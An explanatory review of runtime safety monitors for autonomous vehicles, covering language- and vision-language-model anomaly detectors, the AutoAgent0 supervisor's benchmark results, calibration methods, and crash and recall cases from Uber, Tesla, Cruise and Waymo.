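A lorry carrying traffic lights once confused a Tesla, whose display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) recreated that scene in CARLA, along with stop signs pictured on billboards and strange objects such as an elephant in the next lane. In the recreated scenes, the simulated car stopped in dangerous places, including the middle of junctions.

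Their monitor examined the scene twice a second. A detector turned the camera image into short phrases describing objects, such as a traffic light on a truck. A large language model then assessed whether each object was common and whether it could make the car do something unsafe.

The monitor flagged 46 of 50 anomalies, but it also flagged 22% of ordinary observations and 46% of observations on ordinary drives past traffic lights. At two observations a second, 22% is a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds. The scoring was generous, because a single alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view counted as a detection.

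Most of the mistakes came from the scene descriptions. When the simulator supplied correct descriptions, the monitor flagged all 50 anomalies and its false alarm rate fell to 8%. In two of the failures, changing the order of the objects in the prompt reversed the verdict.

The monitor did not help with ordinary detector errors. It caught 9% of them while flagging 42% of correct outputs, so random alarms at the same rate would have caught more. A monitor based on the detector's own uncertainty caught 80% with a similar false alarm rate.

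Language models are also slow, and a fast vehicle may lose its chance to stop while it waits for an answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a system called AESOP. A small model compares the current scene with stored examples of normal operation. If the scene is too different, a larger model decides whether to carry on or switch to a prepared fallback. While the larger model runs, the planner follows only paths from which the vehicle can still reach all the available fallbacks, which usually makes it slow down.

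The researchers tested this in closed loop with a simulated delivery drone and allowed 1.5 seconds for the larger model's answer. Across 500 scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback site that the model chose. A planner that ignored the delay reached it in 23% of cases, and one that planned a fallback only after the alarm reached it in 15%. The test did not measure whether the model chose the right site. The time allowance was optimistic, since GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average to reason through a scene in the hardware tests, and GPT-4 took 18.9.

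For cars, Sinha and colleagues tested only detection. The best version, which used correct object descriptions from the simulator, caught 95% of anomalies in CARLA with a 5% false alarm rate. A version that worked directly from images caught 86% at the same false alarm rate. Its false alarm rate rose to 57% when its stored examples came only from routes without anomalies, because it flagged unfamiliar streets as abnormal.

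### How AutoAgent0 supervises a driving model

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a supervisor that can override a car's planned path. It works with existing driving models, which turn sensor data directly into a path, and does not retrain them. It has three parts:

1. **Scene check.** A separate detector lists the objects around the car using a camera, lidar and radar. The system can compare this list with the lidar points to find boxes with too few points and clusters of points with no box. A vision-language model then examines the doubtful place in the camera image and answers "keep", "drop" or "uncertain".
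2. **Trajectory check.** A rule-based verifier scores each path that the driving model proposes, using the corrected object list and a map. It rejects paths that score below 0.43.
3. **Recovery planning.** If the verifier rejects every proposed path, a vision-language model chooses from up to 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing on the left. The software generates several versions and the verifier scores them. If all of them fail, the model receives the reasons and chooses again. The car brakes if no manoeuvre passes.

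A "drop" answer is a suppressing response because it removes the object from the verifier's list. Rejecting a path and braking is a cautious response.

The verifier's score is

score = N × D × P × (5T + 5E + 2L)/12

N is 0 if the path leads to a predicted collision within a short time and 1 otherwise. D is 1 if the path ends in a driving or parking lane, 0.5 on the shoulder and 0 off the road. P is 0 if the path fails the time-to-collision test because of a pedestrian. T is 1 if the path passes that test for all road users. E measures progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is 1 if the path ends near the centre of a lane.

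Suppose a path makes full progress and ends in its lane but comes too close in time to another car. Its score is (0 + 5 + 2)/12 ≈ 0.58, so the verifier accepts it. If the other road user is a pedestrian, P sets the score to zero. The verifier therefore trades some risk of this kind for progress around vehicles, but not around pedestrians.

### Results with and without the supervisor

The designers tested AutoAgent0 in closed loop on two benchmarks. Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, each with a familiar route and an altered version with an unusual hazard. NavSafe-∞ has 280 dangerous scenarios with more realistic images. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for collisions and other infractions. The success rate is the share of routes completed without a collision, timeout or other serious infraction. Each table cell gives the result without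 AutoAgent0, then with it.

| Test | Driving model | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, familiar | UniAD | 47.5 → 68.4 | 36.3% → 69.0% |
| Fail2Drive, familiar | SparseDriveV2 | 70.0 → 80.7 | 74.0% → 85.7% |
| Fail2Drive, familiar | BridgeDrive | 91.6 → 91.7 | 95.0% → 95.3% |
| Fail2Drive, altered | UniAD | 44.0 → 69.2 | 27.6% → 69.0% |
| Fail2Drive, altered | SparseDriveV2 | 62.9 → 79.2 | 52.7% → 81.0% |
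| Fail2Drive, altered | BridgeDrive | 81.9 → 85.7 | 75.0% → 85.3% |
| NavSafe-∞ | LTF | 53.0 → 74.8 | 27.7% → 60.5% |
| NavSafe-∞ | DiffusionDrive | 44.8 → 70.9 | 21.0% → 52.3% |
| NavSafe-∞ | SparseDriveV2 | 65.3 → 77.7 | 48.8% → 63.6% |

Most of the newly successful routes on Fail2Drive had previously ended in collisions, and collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared. This is direct evidence that a supervisor can prevent simulated crashes.

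The weaker driving models gained the most from AutoAgent0. Even so, SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0 succeeded on 83.4% of all Fail2Drive routes, slightly fewer than the 85.0% that BridgeDrive completed alone. Replacing a driving model with a stronger one could therefore help about as much as supervising it.

### Where the improvement comes from

The designers added the parts to SparseDriveV2 one at a time to separate their effects. Without recovery planning, the car could only brake in response to a rejected path.

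| Version | Driving score | Success rate | Collisions per 100 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 66.5 | 63.4% | 44.5 |
| With trajectory check | 69.1 | 60.0% | 9.5 |
| With scene check as well | 76.0 | 74.0% | 5.0 |
| With recovery planning as well | 80.0 | 83.4% | 14.5 |
| All parts, with the simulator's true object list | 81.4 | 90.3% | 11.0 |

The trajectory check prevented most of the collisions but did not raise the success rate. Adding the scene check raised it by 14 percentage points, because the verifier missed fewer road users and ghosts caused it to reject fewer paths. Recovery planning added another 9.4 points. Using the true object list added 6.9 more, so perception errors had caused some of the failures that remained after recovery planning.

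These figures do not isolate the benefit of checking plausibility, because some of the improvement may come from better detection. For Fail2Drive, the designers gave the separate detector two extra modules, one for pedestrians and one for static obstacles, and trained them on 4,351 labeled frames from CARLA. They did not test AutoAgent0 without these modules. UniAD and SparseDriveV2 use only cameras, so the supervisor also gave them the benefit of lidar and radar.

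The extra modules cannot explain all of the improvement, because success rates also rose by 15 to 33 percentage points in the NavSafe-∞ tests, which did not use them. But those tests did use a separate detector, and the designers did not report results for the individual parts.

The success of recovery planning depended on how manoeuvres were chosen. Choosing them at random gave a success rate of 73.0%, slightly below the 74.0% for braking alone. Using a vision-language model to choose, with up to three attempts and no feedback, gave 77.3%. Telling the model why the verifier had rejected its earlier choices raised this to 83.4%.

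Those results are for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra had the same success rate and slightly fewer collisions, 12.5 per 100 routes. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 80.5% of routes and had 21 collisions per 100. In one drive, it repeatedly misjudged the motion of a car blocking the road and changed manoeuvres without correcting the mistake.

### Collisions that became stops

With only the trajectory check, there were 40 failed routes and 9.5 collisions per 100 routes, so at least 30 routes per 100 failed without a collision. Many of these probably failed because the car stopped, since braking was the monitor's only response, although other infractions also count as failures.

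The full system left far fewer cars stuck, but *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that some cars still avoided a collision only to stop, mainly where there was too little room to pass an obstacle. The designers did not count these cases. The closest figures come from a run of all 200 routes with Qwen3.5-9B, in which 19 routes reached the limit of 180 simulated seconds without the supervisor and 21 reached it with the supervisor. Nine routes reached the limit both times, so 12 ran out of time only with the supervisor and 10 only without it. It is not known how many of the 12 had ended in a collision without the supervisor.

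A test of stricter and looser verifiers on 34 routes shows the exchange more directly:

| Minimum score to accept a path | Collisions | Timeouts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 85.3% |
| 0.43 (default) | 2 | 2 | 88.2% |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 82.4% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 76.5% |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 64.7% |

Raising the minimum from 0.43 to 0.84 avoided two collisions but added ten timeouts, so the stricter setting does less harm if a collision is more than five times as harmful as a timeout. The success rate is higher at the default because it counts collisions and timeouts equally as failures. The counts are too small for precise conclusions, as the jump to five collisions at 0.45 suggests.

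Recovery planning produced 9.4 more successes per 100 routes than braking alone, but also 9.5 more collisions, or about one extra collision for each extra success. The designers attribute the collisions to the car moving past obstacles instead of waiting behind them, but don't report how severe the collisions were. If many were serious, the version that only brakes would be safer despite its lower score.

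### Other monitors and needless interventions

The designers also compared AutoAgent0 with six other ways of supervising SparseDriveV2, on 160 Fail2Drive routes with one run each.

| Supervisor | Response | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7 | 63.8% |
| Safe-distance rule (RSS) | Brakes when another road user is too close | 69.5 | 55.6% |
| Speed planner | Changes speed on the planned path | 67.7 | 48.8% |
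| Speed and steering planner | Can also leave the planned path | 62.7 | 56.3% |
| Uncertainty monitor | Slows when the driving model has no clear favourite among its paths | 67.6 | 46.3% |
| AESOP, adapted for cars | Continues or stops in a prepared area | 51.0 | 48.8% |
| AESOP with AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | Continues or chooses a manoeuvre | 62.6 | 61.3% |
| AutoAgent0 | Full system | 80.7 | 83.8% |

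All six alternatives lowered the success rate, although three slightly raised the driving score. In one example, the speed planner braked in time but then left the car stuck until time ran out, while AutoAgent0 steered around the obstacle. A monitor can therefore react correctly to danger and still fail the route because it has no way to continue.

The comparison probably favours AutoAgent0. Its own designers adapted the other methods, and a correction from any of those took effect only if the verifier scored it above the original path. In a scene with animals crossing, the safe-distance rule called for braking, but the original path scored higher and the car hit the animals. AESOP also had only one second of simulated time to get an answer from its language model, whereas the simulation paused for AutoAgent0's recovery decisions.

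*AutoAgent0* gives no false alarm rate for interventions. With the full system, SparseDriveV2 triggered recovery about 20 times per kilometre. In a separate timing test, recovery planning started on 11 of 12 routes, including at least five of the six familiar ones. SparseDriveV2 alone succeeds on 74% of familiar routes, so some of these interventions were probably unnecessary. Better perception might not reduce them, because the recovery rate was higher with the true object list, at about 26 times per kilometre.

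The interventions also made the ride rougher. On NavSafe-∞, the share of SparseDriveV2's driving that met limits on acceleration, turning and jerk fell from 93.4% to 76.0%.

### Decisions made while the simulation waits

The simulation paused while the vision-language model chose a manoeuvre, so the model had unlimited time. The median answer took 4.4 seconds with GPT-6 Astra, 4.7 with Opus 5 and 8.9 with Qwen3.5-9B. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 65 metres in 4.7 seconds. The designers accept that their results do not show that the car would be protected during such a delay on a real road.

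The trajectory check was also too slow, even though it doesn't need a new answer from the model each time. Checking a batch of paths took a median of 79 milliseconds on shared processors, while the simulated car updated its controls every 50 milliseconds. The driving model itself took 397 milliseconds. Faster hardware and a simple, independent emergency brake could reduce the problem, but the designers have not tested such a version in real time.

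### How often vision-language models invent or miss road users

The supervisor's judgement also depends on how well its vision-language model recognises what is in the scene. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on listing the road users and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime nuScenes images. Human annotators supplied the correct lists.

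| Model | Completely correct lists | Invented objects | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 1,418 | 2,862 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 154 | 2,123 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 28.7% | 252 | 1,591 |

All three models missed more objects than they hallucinated. GPT-4o, for example, missed about 14 objects for each one it hallucinated. These models are old, and the newer ones that Kelly and colleagues tested are much better at visual perception, though not perfect.

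Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also tried a check that needs no correct answers. LLaVA described each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the first description agreed with the others. This flagged 98% of the wrong descriptions but also 92% of the correct ones, so it was little better than flagging everything. This experiment counted 690 descriptions as correct, although only 78 of LLaVA's lists had fully matched the human labels in the main test, so its standard for a correct description must have been looser.

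### Calibrating a monitor to limit missed dangers

If a model's raw answers are unreliable, engineers can adjust its alarm threshold using examples with known outcomes. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, which picks the threshold by rank, as Kapoor and colleagues did to limit missed conditions. The monitor draws the planned path on the front camera image and gives the image to a vision-language model. A small classifier then uses the model's internal features to estimate the probability that following the path would cause a collision within 2.5 seconds.

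Suppose engineers have 29 recorded paths that really led to collisions and want to miss at most 10% of such paths (the example is invented):

1. They score each recorded path as 1 minus its estimated probability of collision. A path with an estimate of 70% scores 0.3, and a high score means that the monitor nearly overlooked the danger.
2. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position 0.9 × (29 + 1) = 27. Suppose it is 0.8.
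3. The monitor raises an alarm for any new path that scores 0.8 or less, which means an estimated collision probability of at least 20%.

If a new dangerous path comes from the same population as the 29, its score is equally likely to take any of the 30 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the path only if its score ranks 28th, 29th or 30th, so the chance of a miss is 3/30, or 10%, however poor the original estimates were. Poor estimates make the monitor raise more false alarms instead.

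The full method gives more weight to recorded scenes that resemble the current one. It then corrects the threshold with a separate set of examples to preserve the overall bound. Marques and colleagues tested it on CARLA images with two vision-language models and a target of at most 10% missed.

| Model | Version | Dangerous frames flagged | Safe frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Raw answers | 4.6% | 0.3% |
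| Qwen3-VL-8B | Calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Raw answers | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The calibrated monitor came close to its target, but with Qwen it raised about three false alarms for each correct one. Dangerous frames made up 16% of this test. If only 1 planned path in 10,000 were dangerous, the same rates would give about 5,800 false alarms for each dangerous path caught.

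The bound also assumes that new driving resembles the recorded examples and that the order of the examples does not matter. Neither was strictly true in the test. All 40,455 frames came from 90 drives, so many were nearly identical, and the test scenarios differed from those used for calibration. The bound is an average over all dangerous paths, so a monitor could meet it while missing nearly every danger of one rare kind, such as a pedestrian on a motorway.

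The test used separate frames and the alarms never affected the car, so it shows how many alarms the bound raises but not how many collisions it prevents.

### Comparing a model's reasons with its planned path

Some end-to-end driving models produce a written reason for each planned path, which a monitor can check even without an object list. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied one such model, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5. A reason it produces might be that the car will change lanes because the vehicle ahead is slow. They collected 150 reasons with their planned paths from simulated drives and examined whether each reason fit the scene and whether the path carried out the stated manoeuvre.

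Human annotators judged 50 of the 150 reasons unreliable. In 43 of these, the reason relied on something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Reasons for keeping the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, compared with only 16 of 42 for changing lanes.

Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the planned path. The path was unsafe in seven of those 26 cases, compared with two of the other 74. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, though most mismatches were harmless.

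The researchers then used language models to detect mismatches automatically. Raw coordinates can mislead such a check. In one example, the stated plan was to nudge left around a bin. The car did move left relative to the lane, but the road curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. With lane positions added, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 21 of the 26 mismatches instead of 18, and its false alarms fell from 15 to 4.

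As a safety monitor, this version flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. It cannot catch an unsafe path that matches the reason given for it. Yu and colleagues removed unreliable reasons by hand before this test, which excluded 8 of the 17 unsafe paths in the full collection. A car would need another check to identify unreliable reasons while driving.

Speed and accuracy again conflicted. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took a median of 3.75 seconds per check, while Alpamayo can produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities instead of text, took about 0.1 seconds but raised 22 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs. Waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of a small Qwen model's alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches it caught from 88% to 60%. As in the conformal test, none of these alarms changed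 the driving.

### Traffic behind the car and other gaps

The AutoAgent0 scores measure how often the car collided or ran out of time, but not how much danger its stops created for traffic behind it. A car that times out in a fast lane gets the same timeout penalty as one that times out beside the kerb.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, 14 metres apart. The first brakes at 7 metres per second squared for an object that isn't there. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard, but hits the first car because stopping safely would have required a gap of about 21 metres. If the first car instead slows at 2 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by only about 3 metres. To measure this harm, a closed-loop test needs following drivers with realistic gaps, reaction times and distractions, and must record their collisions too.

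Simulated images can also make perception easier or harder than on a real road. Elhafsi and colleagues found that their detector sometimes described CARLA's stop signs as pictures on billboards, perhaps because of the lighting. But AutoAgent0's extra detector modules were trained and tested in the same simulator, which may have given them an advantage. The Fail2Drive tests also supplied an accurate lane map, which a real car may not have at new roadworks.

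Half of the Fail2Drive routes contain an unusual hazard by design, so, like the photograph tests, they give little indication of how often a supervisor would interrupt normal driving. Estimating that would require simulating thousands of kilometres of everyday traffic and counting both needless stops and avoided collisions.

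## Crashes, recalls and false braking on public roads

Public roads have the everyday traffic and distracted drivers that simulators lack, but outsiders mostly learn about the drives that went wrong. Crash investigations and recall filings describe some of these drives in enough detail to show where an assumption about what is plausible caused harm, and sometimes whether a plausibility check could have acted in time.

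### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and found that radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software kept detecting her until impact but never labelled her a pedestrian.

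| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
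| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and past positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but each time her label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions that would have shown this.

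Uber's system also assumed that pedestrians cross at crossings. It assigned no goal to pedestrians elsewhere, though it could still predict from their movement that they would cross if it had continuously labelled them as pedestrians. The NTSB lists this assumption among the reasons for the wrong predictions. Uber had reason to doubt the assumption, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators had occasionally encountered people crossing between junctions.

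### A delay to prevent false braking

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard or the human operator time to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down at a phone streaming a television show.

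When the delay ended, a second rule allowed the software to brake at maximum force only if that could prevent the collision entirely. It no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The delay was not the only obstacle. From the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how fast it could build up, so reaching that level took 1.4 seconds. Braking immediately within these limits would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 miles per hour. After the crash, Uber allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have lowered it to about 23. (Both estimates ignore any lag in the brakes themselves.)

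Uber also removed the delay and let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable collision. The new software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and included crossing the road between junctions among pedestrians' possible goals. In Uber's simulation of the crash, it recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. By then, Uber was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop. A slow car needs less distance to stop and can wait longer for clear evidence, so these tests are a poor guide to false braking at 45 miles per hour.

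### Whether a check would have helped her

A temporal rule could have raised an alarm in time. The earlier example flagged an object whose label changed from pedestrian to car and back within a second. A similar rule for "vehicle" and "other" would have fired by about 2.7 seconds before the impact, when the label had switched several times. Under the braking limits of the time, the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact to stop short of her, half a second after the alarm. Even slowing at a gentle 2 metres per second squared from the moment of the alarm would have cut the impact speed to about 31 miles per hour.

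But the rule works only if the software keeps an object's history when its label changes. Uber's software treated the woman as a new object after each change, so a check that relied on the software's own object histories might have found nothing inconsistent. The check would have had to match objects by position instead. Distant objects may also switch often between "vehicle" and "other", which would cause many false alarms.

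A check that suppressed detections on the same evidence could have made things worse. It might have deleted her because the detection flickered, or because pedestrians were rare on that road. A count in June 2018 found 66 pedestrians and about 16,800 vehicles in a day on that stretch, so a prior from those figures would favour "vehicle" over "pedestrian" by about 250 to 1. The car still needed to brake for her, however improbable she was, as with the pedestrian on the motorway.

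Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, a more independent safeguard, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. In a test-track reconstruction, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### A trailer mistaken for an overhead sign

A check against ghost objects may have contributed to an earlier death. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, hit the semitrailer of a truck that was crossing the highway in front of it, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007*, a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, states that Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot,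 was on. The emergency braking system gave no warning and did not brake, and the driver did not brake either.

Tesla said neither the driver nor Autopilot had detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, added that the radar filters out what looks like an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking. If that is what happened, the camera missed the trailer, and a check meant to suppress false detections then discarded the radar's evidence of it.

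The NTSB put less weight on the sky as an explanation and found that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path. NHTSA likewise considered such crossings beyond what emergency braking of that time could be expected to handle. On this account, a plausibility check would have had no correct detection to confirm or reject. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation.

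The two explanations could both be true, but they call for different remedies. The camera system needs better training or a second sensor if it cannot recognise the side of a truck, while the radar filter needs a better way to tell trucks from signs if it discarded the truck. Height would distinguish them, since a car fits under a sign but not under a trailer. However, car radars of that period measured height poorly.

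In September 2016, Tesla described a different filter that used location. Its cars would record where drivers safely passed stationary objects detected by radar, and the system would add these objects to a list of harmless ones. For an object not on the list, the car would brake mildly at first and harder as a collision became more certain. The design is sensible because a truck across the road would not be on the list, and braking mildly for a sign does little harm.

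The filter Tesla described in 2016 did not end such crashes. On 1 March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove beneath a semitrailer in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. CFJC Today's *NTSB* (2019) calls this crash strikingly similar to the earlier one. In both, the car failed to stop and the trailer sheared off its roof. Tesla had changed its hardware and software between the two crashes, so the second is not a test of the 2016 filter.

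### A bus that bent and a pickup that faced backwards

In other crashes, the software detected an object correctly but mispredicted how it would move. In March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at about 10 miles per hour. According to Cruise, the car had detected both sections of the bus. When the front section went out of view, the software predicted the rear section's movement from where it expected the front to go. The rear section was directly ahead and slowing down, but the software gave more weight to its prediction than to its measurement of the rear section. Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles.

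A plausibility check might use the knowledge that the two halves of a bus move together, but here that knowledge reinforced the error. A check that compared the rear section's predicted position with its measured position would have found a growing gap without any knowledge of buses. Whether it would have found the gap early enough depends on how quickly the gap grew.

In December 2023, two robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck kept facing different ways. Waymo later recalled the software in 444 vehicles.

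A motion check could have flagged that the pickup was facing one way and moving another, and it would probably have had time to do so because the mismatch persisted. But a rule like Autoware's, which removes objects travelling at more than 45 degrees to the lane, could have deleted the pickup if the rule used the direction the pickup faced as its direction of travel. The second car had a fresh view of the pickup but ran the same software, so it made the same mistake.

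### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's 2026 recalls involve a different failure. Each traffic cone in a row can be a plausible object in the right place, even when the car fails to recognize that the cones together close a lane.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo reported that cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times on 11 and 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

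The second cause is that the car's planner trades one danger for another. Moving away from fast traffic is normally right, but the planner may rate the lane behind the cones as safer because it is empty.

An ordinary check on reported objects would probably not have helped. The car could detect every cone correctly, and a co-occurrence check would not flag cones on a freeway. A row of cones also does not show which side is closed, since drivers in the open lane pass the same cones. A check against a stored map could reinforce the mistake, because the map shows the closed lane as open. The car needs a rule about the whole arrangement of cones, or a current list of closures from the road authority. Such a list could have worked well for the Phoenix events, because those closures were planned.

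Waymo's June remedy changed both its software and its operations. The new software recognises construction zones better and ranks them above other freeway hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. The operational changes help to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff assist a car that has entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

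*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none caused a collision or injury. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, which use either the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's driving system.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" and a car that appeared to try to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which police slow all lanes at once. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other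 markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the restriction.

At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. Avoiding freeways removes the risk without requiring the cars to recognise closed lanes, but it also gives up the freeway service that this recognition was meant to make possible.

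### Correct alarms with the wrong response

In some of Waymo's other recalls, the car detected the danger but responded too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that slowed down but did not stop when they detected a lane that might be too flooded to drive through. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that one car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio on 20 April. In the break-even condition, the detection rate d may have been high while r, the share of flagged errors that the response repairs, was low. Slowing down is a good response to an object that might be a false detection, but it does not help much if the car then enters deep water.

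As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. Like the freeway decision in November, these changes keep the car away from scenes its software cannot yet handle.

Cars can also end a cautious response too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether the software update failed, because most of the violations came after it.

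The same article describes a second recall from November 2026. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November. An officer who disappears from view has usually not left the junction. AdROD, the defence that searches harder for a suddenly lost object, uses a similar idea. In this case the car would also have to remember the officer's instruction.

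### Braking for nothing

False braking usually leaves less evidence than a crash. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of unexpected braking in about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Over nine months, it had received 354 complaints from drivers whose cars had slowed sharply while driver assistance was on, in some cases repeatedly on one trip. At that point NHTSA knew of no crashes or injuries from the problem.

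Tesla had stopped fitting radar to these models in 2021, which removed one way to cross-check the cameras. The timing suggests that this change may have caused the false braking, but complaints alone are not enough to confirm it or to establish how often drivers mistook justified braking for a fault.

In 2015, Honda recalled about 48,000 Acura cars because their emergency braking could mistake a metal fence or guardrail for an obstacle ahead. The metal was real, so a check only for the presence of a solid object would have confirmed the alarm. A check on the object's position could have helped, since a fence beside the road is outside every lane. This case supports letting such a check suppress braking, provided the car can locate the edge of the lane accurately.

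In 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and emergency braking. Tesla traced the fault to a lost connection between two chips, which could make the software report wrong speeds for other vehicles. A motion check like the one Buerkle and colleagues tested might have caught these errors if the wrong speeds appeared suddenly.

The recalls therefore give designers reasons to make braking both more and less sensitive. Uber added a delay because it feared false braking, and removed it after a death. A company that makes its emergency braking more sensitive after a crash may later have to recall it for stopping on an empty road. Without figures for both missed and false braking, designers may overcorrect each time.

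### What companies publish about their own checks

Companies have described some of their runtime checks, mostly without error rates. Waymo's safety reports mention independent collision-avoidance systems that back up the main driving software. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology, describes a design in which cameras build one complete model of the surroundings while radar and lidar build another. The company argues that it can validate the two systems separately with far less driving. That argument holds only if the two rarely fail at the same time.

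Waymo publishes results for the car as a whole, and Potter quotes its claims of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human-driven vehicles. These figures matter more to the public than the accuracy of any single check. But they combine the effects of detection, planning, remote assistance and the choice of roads, so they cannot show whether a particular check prevented crashes or only caused extra stops. A car can also drive into closed lanes and still have an excellent crash record if no worker is in the way.

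According to the June recall filing, cars slow down when they may be in a construction zone, but the filing doesn't include figures for how often they slow down for a zone that isn't there or how many real zones they still fail to detect.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

To judge a check, one needs to know how often each of four things happens. Public records cover them very unevenly:

| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
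|---|---|---|
| The check raises an alarm | A crash may be avoided, and few people outside the company hear of it | The car brakes needlessly, and someone may complain |
| The check stays silent | A crash may follow, and investigators may examine it | Ordinary driving, which leaves no report |

Investigators cannot estimate a check's detection rate from crash reports, however many they read, because each report enters the collection only after the check has failed. Suppose a check misses five errors and each leads to a crash. It may have caught 95 other errors, for a detection rate of 95%, or none, but investigators would receive the same five reports in either case.

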